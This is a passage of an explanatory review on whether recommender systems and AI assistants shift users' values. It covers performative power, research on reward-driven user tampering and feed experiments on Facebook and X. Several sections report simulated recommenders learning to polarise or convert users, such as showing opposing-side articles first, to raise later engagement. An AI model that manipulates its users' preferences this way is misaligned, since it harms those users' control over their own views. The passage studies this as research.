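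For a later experiment, reported in *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used it in their everyday searches, and the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original top result fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On searches that brought up a box of shopping offers, moving the top result down one place and showing advertisements and boxes cut its clicks by 66 per cent, compared with leaving it first on a page without them.

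The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so these figures may not hold exactly for everyone. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places, in the case that led it to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. In a thought experiment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also combine their 66 per cent figure with assumptions about where a rival shopping site's visitors come from, and suggest that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

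Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would therefore find support for almost any order tested. Still, Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there, so the original ranking also reflected what people were looking for, and the clicks were shaped by both this and the order of the results.

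The experiment shows considerable power over behaviour, but it could not have detected a change in values. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what the person does in later searches. This assumption is reasonable for clicks, but a change in values would have to last beyond a single search.

### Ammann's argument that prediction simplifies values

Ammann (2023), in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, uses performative power to understand how AI systems could change people's values. She treats it as a measure of a firm's ability to cause value change from outside. In a footnote, she says that other things may change too, but she expects that a good part of the change will typically be in values. The search experiment suggests that this is a large assumption, since a firm can have a lot of performative power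 over clicks without changing anyone's values.

When such steering does change people's values, she considers it illegitimate, because they took no meaningful part in directing the change and the platform made it harder for them to correct its course. The platform did this by choosing the order of their options and showing them content that was compelling in the moment, whether or not it fit their values. She left undecided the case of Finley, the listener who came to love jazz through recommended videos.

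Ammann also argues that steering by recommender systems will tend to make people's behaviour more predictable, which often means making their values simpler, more alike or more polarised. Her reason is that the firms that run these systems need to make money, for instance from advertising, and can exploit behaviour that they can predict.

She expects the same from AI assistants. People can't specify in advance everything they want, so an assistant has to guess. It could improve its measured performance by making its user easier to predict. In her example, an assistant narrows a user's tastes until the user always asks for a burger and fries instead of trying new dishes. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the user may lose both a richer set of values and control over how those values develop.

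A person who always orders a burger has narrower preferences about food, but may still value novelty and look for it in books or travel. That value changes only if the person stops caring about trying new things, and we could not tell this from the orders or the assistant's accuracy.

The mathematics only partly supports her claim about direction. As the example of the jazz fans shows, a firm that wants the lowest possible prediction error has a reason to make people's choices more one-sided. But firms want revenue, and accurate prediction is only one means to it. An advertising-funded service may earn more from a listener who switches unpredictably between jazz and folk for six hours a day than from one who reliably plays an hour of jazz.

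### What studies of popularity bias measured

Ammann says the pressure towards predictability is well documented, and she cites studies of popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to favour items that are already popular. By her description, those studies found that the content platforms recommend became less diverse. A change in what people are shown doesn't establish that their values changed, because they might ignore the recommendations, or listen to the same popular songs for a month without coming to care about anything different.

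A loss of diversity can mean that each person's tastes become narrower or that people become more alike, and one can happen without the other. Suppose each subscriber to a music service listens only to a favourite genre, and the service introduces all of them to the same ten hits. Each person now hears a wider range of music, but the subscribers have become more alike. If a service instead took people with mixed tastes and played each of them only a favourite genre, each person's listening would narrow while people became less alike. Evidence that recommendations make people more alike is therefore not evidence that they narrow anyone's tastes.

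A better test of Ammann's claim would be to turn off the recommendations after some months and check whether people's choices stayed narrow, including in parts of life the service didn't cover.

### Side effects and incentives

Micah Carroll, who led the paper about Alice and her health assistant, replied to Ammann that recommender systems will not necessarily try to make people more predictable. Most of them, he said, choose the item a user is most likely to engage with now and cannot reason about how the user will change over time. Clickbait may be the best way to get the next click but make the user harder to predict later. He added that even a system with longer-term goals might do better by making someone's values less predictable, as long as those values stayed within a range where almost anything the system did would earn a high reward.

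Carroll distinguishes accidental side effects from incentivised influence. A side effect is an influence that happens even though the system's objective does not reward it, much as the arrival of television changed how people took in information. He thinks popularity bias and homogenisation have mostly been studied as side effects. Influence is incentivised when changing the user is part of the best way for the system to score well. Carroll expects such incentives mainly in systems trained by reinforcement learning, or something like it, to maximise engagement over a long period.

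Sharadin's main example, from medicine, shows why the difference can matter morally. Some researchers have proposed models that predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose model has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor shows them gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's answer lowers the model's accuracy score. Sharadin argues that shaping preferences as a means to accuracy is wrong. But he does not think using a model is wrong merely because hearing any prediction may shift patients' preferences a little.

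Ammann's test of legitimacy depends on how much control the person had, not on what the system was optimising for. By that test, a side effect that nobody noticed could be as illegitimate as a deliberate campaign. The distinction between side effects and rewarded influence matters more for forecasting, because a more capable system will probably get better at any influence its objective rewards, whereas its side effects could grow, shrink or change direction.

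Ammann largely agreed with Carroll, accepting that current recommender systems are short-sighted in the way he described. She clarified that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it. She also argued that whether an influence counts as a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser.

This could happen through ordinary product testing. Suppose a firm tries two feeds, each optimised only for the next click, on separate groups of users for three months and keeps the one whose users are watching more at the end. If that feed wins because its users have come to like celebrity gossip more, the firm has selected for that change, even though the software wasn't optimising for it and the staff didn't intend it. Hardt and colleagues list such experiments as one way a firm can carry out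 ex-post optimisation.

Ammann also described a possible future in which AI systems make so many economic decisions that the economy as a whole steers people, even if no single system has an incentive to. She traced part of the problem to economics but found little comfort in that, because she thought it would be extremely hard to keep AI out of commercial use.

Her answer explains how a firm could steer people with short-sighted software, but it doesn't show that the steering would make their values simpler. The firm in the example tests feeds and keeps whichever earns more, so it would keep a more varied feed if variety held people's attention for longer.

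Carroll also objected that talk of performative power makes the problem seem to lie with firms that put profit ahead of their users. He thinks a completely benevolent firm would face it too. To train an assistant for a user's long-term good, the firm would have to specify which changes in the user's values are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that correctly. If the firm told the assistant to maximise how much its user enjoys dinner over the next ten years, it might still get the burger-and-fries assistant, because someone who has learned to want only burgers is easy to please.

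## Systems rewarded for changing their users, 2019 to 2024

Carroll's worry about reinforcement learning echoed an argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that software designed to win clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by finding things they already like. A person whose clicks are easy to predict is easier to serve, and he thought people with more extreme political views were easier to predict. He wrote as if this were already happening, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His wider argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that nobody can list and correctly weight everything a machine should care about, so a machine that optimises a fixed list will go wrong.

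In a 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. He reasoned that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they would click on today. He also noted that a feed can make someone more predictable by giving them new information, without changing what they want. For example, it can introduce them to a channel whose next videos they will want to see.

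Carroll's objection to Ammann also applies to Russell's example, because an algorithm that maximises only the next click is not rewarded for changing a user in ways that lead to more clicks later. Russell's argument requires a system that also optimises for later rewards, and YouTube was already experimenting with one.

### Why the user becomes part of the problem to solve

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described how Google used reinforcement learning to choose among millions of YouTube videos. Their aim was to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction, which they measured by signals such as clicks and watch time. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward, and the state and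 action together determine what state comes next. Here the state is a summary of the user and the action is a recommendation. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $\pi$ is the policy. A recommendation can raise the total reward by suiting the user as they are now, or by moving them into a state in which they will watch more later. The formula does not distinguish between the two. This is right for a chess program, since the purpose of a move is to reach a better position, but a recommender system reaches a better position by changing a person.

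Suppose a viewer would watch 10 minutes of cooking videos tonight or 8 minutes of celebrity gossip. The cooking videos don't change her tastes, so she would watch 10 minutes every night. The gossip makes her want more, so she would watch 11 minutes on each later night. A system that maximizes only tonight's viewing time would show her cooking. Over a week, she would watch 70 minutes of cooking or 74 of gossip, so a system that maximizes viewing time for the whole week would show her gossip.

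A shortcut in YouTube's method probably weakened this incentive. The system learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown people, and each video got credit for the viewing that followed it. The later recommendations in those logs also came from the earlier recommenders, and to keep their estimates stable, Chen and colleagues ignored how the new policy would change those later recommendations. The system would therefore give too little credit to a plan that increases viewing only if several recommendations change together. Repeated retraining on new logs might still move the system gradually toward such a plan.

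### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how easily a system can start to exploit its influence on people. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes the crashes it predicts rarer. They worried about systems that improve their scores by causing such shifts when their designers wanted them to improve by making better predictions.

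"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (2020) distinguished incentives that exist from incentives that a system will act on. An incentive exists if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Many recommender systems might be safe only because their training hides the incentive to change users, in which case an engineer could reveal it by accident.

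To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always defecting therefore averages minus half a point per round, while always cooperating averages zero. Cooperating gives up points now for more later, as changing a user's tastes would. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's score, so it should always defect. With the ordinary training method, it almost always defected.

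They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward was unchanged, but programs that had been cooperating were benefiting from their earlier moves, so the copying step favoured them. The firm that tested two feeds and kept the one with more viewing did something similar.

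Even without the copying step, short-sightedness was hard to guarantee. The researchers set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, to ignore future rewards, but it still mostly cooperated in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its moves, so it attributed points earned by its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders predicted clicks equally well, those with population-based training changed users' interests more than the others if accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less if it was below. The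 incentive to change users may therefore matter more for stronger systems, though this is one toy environment.

After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were typically of one kind. Some of this change came from users leaving, so a feed's audience can become more uniform even if the feed doesn't change the users who stay. This selection effect can be mistaken for influence, as it could in the shoe shop's sales figures.

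### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans studied the same incentive in systems trained by reinforcement learning. They use "user tampering" to mean changing users' opinions or preferences through recommendations to get more engagement from them later.

They explain the incentive with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but the student interested in politics is more likely to click on an article about national politics. People's interests therefore affect their future clicks, even though the system can't observe those interests directly. What people read can also change their interests, so a recommendation can affect the system's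 later reward by changing what the user is interested in.

A system whose recommendations affect users' preferences can learn to tamper with those preferences if doing so increases its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition is hard to apply to a real platform because nobody can observe that world. In a simulation, though, researchers know exactly how recommendations affect users.

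The simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system recommended 30 articles to a user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, each article from the other side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. This assumption was based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

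A rough calculation shows why tampering could increase clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average if the user did not change. Suppose instead that showing ten right-wing articles first were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75 per cent limit. The right-wing articles would get about one click and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would get 15, for a total of 16.

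Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, and recommended what that user already liked. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not included in training.

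A much simpler system earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training kept settling on tampering although a safer policy was nearly as good. But the small difference in reward also supports Freitas-Groff's doubt. If tampering adds so little even in a simulation designed to allow it, a real system might never detect the benefit among the other reasons people click.

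The simulation also provides little evidence about values. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but they simulate changes in how likely users are to click. They describe the environment as highly abstracted, and suggest testing longer sessions and users whose interests also change for outside reasons.

### Users who adapt to what they expect

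*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences change in response to a feed. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the closer an item lies to that direction, the more the user enjoys it. Users choose from a list of items with some randomness, and the list also affects what they expect to see in future. They then tend to shift towards preferences that would let them enjoy the feed they expect. For example, a user who expects a feed full of gossip would be better off liking gossip. The model adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

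All the users started with preferences near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. They then compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long term.

The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one small region of the circle. The short-horizon one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, used to approximate a natural preference shift, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. The table gives three scores for the items users chose, and a higher score means a better match.

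| Preferences used to score the items | Short-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement, but by the users' original preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth slightly less than nothing. A platform that measured only engagement would see the first row and conclude that the long-horizon system was better. (A version that penalised such shifts avoided most of them and gave up some engagement.)

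Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they caution that this would not happen in every real setting. They also say that their "preferences" only explain what a user chooses at a given moment and do not capture long-term preferences well. A large shift in these "preferences" therefore need not reflect a change in values.

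### When the reward function itself can change

In all these simulations, the person whose clicks earn the reward late in the process may want different things from the person who was there at the start. In their 2024 paper, which introduced Alice and her health assistant, Carroll and colleagues made this change part of the mathematics. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Theirs, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a family of them:

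$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
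- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward for a step, as the person would judge it in cognitive state $\theta$.

The system's action can thus change both the world and the person who judges it. A designer who wants to add up the rewards has to decide which version of the person should judge each step. Two natural choices are the real-time objective and the initial-reward objective:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}=r_0(\theta_0)+r_1(\theta_1)+\cdots+r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})$$

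$$U_{\mathrm{IR}}=r_0(\theta_0)+r_1(\theta_0)+\cdots+r_{H-1}(\theta_0)$$

Here $r_t(\theta)$ is the reward that the person would assign to step $t$ in cognitive state $\theta$, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The real-time objective evaluates each step using the person's state at that step ($\theta_t$), while the initial-reward objective evaluates every step using their state at the start ($\theta_0$). Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the real-time objective, because a click reflects how the user feels when they click.

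The example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows what can go wrong with the real-time objective. At each step, the system can push conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores a push at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a push has changed him, he scores further pushes at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops pushing, he returns to his natural state.

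| Steps counted | Total if the system pushes every time | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system leaves Bob alone when it plans one or two steps ahead, but it converts him at once when it plans three or more, although he would have objected strongly beforehand.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that, if these numbers are right, Bob's later satisfaction does outweigh his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up satisfaction over time and compare the scores of two different Bobs. Letting the natural Bob raise his objection to match the length of the horizon wouldn't help, because the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and so on without end. A system that counts clicks makes the comparison anyway, because it gives a click the same weight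 before and after the change.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the system then scores every push of conspiracy content at −100 and never makes one. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system will push conspiracy content forever. If he stops being one by chance, it will pull him back, because his old reward function still scores each push at 100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because the system may have kept him in a state where he asks for more of the same.

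Judging an AI system by its user's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

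### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about the real-time objective, which doesn't depend on the numbers in Bob's case. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, and some action available to the system permanently switches the person from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch.

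This is because the switch lowers the reward only once, whereas the gain recurs. If Bob's first objection counted for −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still give a higher total reward from the 113th step. The theorem applies to a simplified world in which each action has only one possible outcome, and it describes the best possible policy, which a real system might not find.

Keeping a system's horizon short rules out influence that takes many steps and makes some of the remaining influence unprofitable, as it did with Bob. But it can also lead the system to ignore engagement it will lose later by influencing users. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait, items whose headlines promise more than they deliver. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which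 lowers engagement afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next step always picks clickbait for a user who still trusts it. One that optimizes over more steps shows news and keeps the user's trust, at least until the final step, when there is no future engagement to lose.

One of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons was to avoid clickbait. The change could create an incentive to alter users' tastes, but it was partly an attempt to treat them better. The right horizon depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given setting and when their harms appear.

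A cognitive state includes more than values, so influence in this model need not change them. Bob's conversion mainly changes his beliefs, and the clickbait reader loses trust in a feed. The model also doesn't determine whether influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as Bob's in a more sympathetic story, in which Diana is slumped on a couch with her phone and resents her AI trainer's nudges to exercise, but welcomes them once she gets going.

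### How far deployed systems look ahead

The theory matters only if companies train recommenders over long horizons, and some have. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning had significantly improved the performance of real recommender systems, and mentioned work led by YouTube and Meta. Their 2024 paper cites an effort to increase user retention on a billion-user short-video service.

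But this still doesn't seem to be the norm. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the technology company VK, write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that developers typically optimise recommenders for immediate feedback such as clicks. They add that even some deployed systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a separate ranking model rather than optimise long-term reward. They also list obstacles to using reinforcement learning, including sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward and the difficulty of testing a new policy on old data.

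Their own system recommends music. A like earns one point, and playing a track earns up to a tenth of a point, depending on how much of it the listener hears. The system maximises the total over a session, an unbroken run of recommended tracks, and each track counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A like 20 tracks ahead is therefore worth about 12 per cent of a like now, and one 50 tracks ahead about 0.5 per cent. Developing a listener's taste over months would add little to the total.

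Discounting future rewards limits influence that carries a large penalty, but a system still has an incentive to influence users when the penalty is small. If the system in Bob's example applied the same 10 per cent discount over an endless horizon, converting him would earn a total reward of 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Converting him would stop being worthwhile only if his first objection scored below −800.

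Matveev and colleagues also move closer to the kind of planning that YouTube's shortcut discouraged. Their training accounts for how a new policy would change several later recommendations as well as the current one. A further procedure simulates the listener's future responses and picks the track with the highest predicted long-term return. They tested the method on recorded listening data and a model of user feedback, so the experiments show what it can optimise but not whether listeners' tastes would change.

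Evidence about real users is harder to get. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Their 2024 paper cites clickbait as a documented influence that fits the theory. But clickbait results from optimizing for the next click, so it doesn't show that any system has learned to change users' tastes to increase its later reward.

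Researchers could not tell from a platform's engagement figures alone whether long-horizon training had changed its users. Engagement could rise because the system had changed people, because it had found more of what they already liked, or because dissatisfied users had left. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to long-horizon and short-horizon feeds, track those who quit, and ask both groups, away from the app, what they care about.

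## Experiments on social media feeds, 2020 to 2026

Outside researchers can rarely control how far ahead a platform's recommender plans. Many have instead run simpler experiments comparing an algorithmic feed, which software selects and orders, with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Most of these experiments measured political attitudes, and many included affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

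### Turning the algorithm off

For three months during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and left the others on the usual algorithms. The experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), included more than 20,000 users of each platform.

People given chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related experiments reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims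 that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither changed political attitudes.

Critics objected to Meta's part in the research, which the company ran jointly with outside academics on its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and the design, though the company said it had no authority to restrict the findings.

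Another criticism is that, for part of the study, the control group's algorithmic feed showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to make such news less visible. According to University College Dublin, Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors found that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. The changes mainly weaken the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. They also mean that the experiment can't show how people's attitudes under the two feeds would have compared if Facebook had kept its normal algorithm throughout.

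The most important limitation for studying value change is that the participants had already been using algorithmic feeds. Someone who came to love jazz through five years of using a feed might still love it after three months without the feed. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off therefore can't distinguish an algorithm that never changed anyone from one whose effects persist without it.

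### Turning it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. At the start of the study, 76 per cent of the participants were using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people in the United States who completed the final survey, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

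The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more engagement or a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
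| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | 0.002 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the last, but switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. In the raw figures, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

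The comparison that tested switching off included about three times as many people as the one that tested switching on, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. The effects of switching on seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to test such differences reliably.

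These results are evidence of changed attitudes and priorities. The policy priorities come closest to values, because the researchers asked people to rank issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by importance. But someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because they now believe it is rising, without caring any more about safety. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), concluded that the algorithm had influenced specific positions within people's existing ideological frameworks but had not changed their political identities. That fits the data, although seven weeks is a short time for a political identity to change.

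### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues collected posts from some participants' feeds to find out why the two directions differed. The posts the algorithm showed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely. Posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often, while posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often.

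People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following some of the accounts it showed them. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Following new accounts also affected what people would see without the algorithm. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could inspect, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

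People who switched the algorithm off made no comparable change in the other direction. They kept following mostly the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still included posts from accounts they may have first found through the algorithm.

This could reconcile the X result with the earlier one from Meta. A Facebook user who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 would still have seen posts from friends and pages that the algorithm had helped them find. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. Leaving the platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm.

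But the evidence that the effects persist is indirect. Each participant had one assigned feed for the whole experiment, so the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence by comparing people who began without the algorithm with people who began with it. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) overstates this evidence when it says that the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed".

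Those groups differed from the outset. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older on average, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for hard news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but unmeasured ones may remain. For example, people who want more control over what they read might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one. The two platforms also differ, and X in 2023 was unusually political. To test persistence directly, researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, then off for seven, and then survey the same people again.

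### Persistence and legitimacy

If the effects do persist, the switch between feeds gives users less control than it seems to. Ammann's test of legitimacy depends on that control, and the switch is the obvious way to exercise it. But a user who turns the algorithm off is still influenced by the accounts it led them to follow, and may not realize that it helped shape the feed they have returned to.

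A lasting effect can be legitimate. A good history book can also change someone's politics for years, and few people would object.

Users chose to follow these activist accounts and could easily unfollow them, which also counts against calling the change illegitimate. In this they resemble Daniel, the patient jazz listener. But Daniel went looking for jazz, whereas these users chose from posts a system showed them, probably without knowing which way the selection leaned.

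Following an account therefore seems to give people real but partial control. They can shape what they see next but, as in Finley's case, this helps them correct a change in themselves only if they notice it. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing participants afterwards how their feed had leaned. If most participants kept following the accounts and stood by their new views, that would favour the benign reading, though Crisp might reply that the feed had also shaped how they reacted to learning of its slant.

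Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting happened to be more conservative, and that the change in attitudes may have been a by-product. If so, the algorithm had no incentive to change anyone's politics, and Carroll would call the change a side effect. Ammann's test would give the same result whether or not the algorithm had such an incentive.

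### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, so it can't show which posts influence people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. They built a browser extension that intercepted people's algorithmic feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

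The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three. For some of the 1,256 participants it then moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. For others it added hostile posts from their own side of politics. In a survey afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these shifts equal about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans.

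The 2023 experiment on X found no change in affective polarisation, but it tested a different intervention. Gauthier and colleagues swapped one ordinary feed for another, while Piccardi and colleagues later removed almost all of the posts most likely to cause hostility. The Piccardi experiment is better evidence of how a feed could affect people's feelings, and the Gauthier experiment is better evidence of what X's actual algorithm did.

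People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey a day after the experiment ended found no significant difference in their emotions. The survey did find the difference in warmth towards the other party, but nobody has established whether that difference lasted beyond that day.

The experiment could not have detected a change in values. Participants answered questions about their personal values and political attitudes before it began, but the final survey repeated only the political questions. If it had also repeated the questions on values, the researchers could have checked whether participants' values had changed along with their thermometer ratings.

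*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar effects persist over a longer period. For six months from September 2024, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of some of the 9,386 participants and left the feeds of a control group unchanged. The five methods of altering feeds included promoting compassionate posts while demoting insults, and adding news from a range of credible sources. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they rated their own party less warmly.

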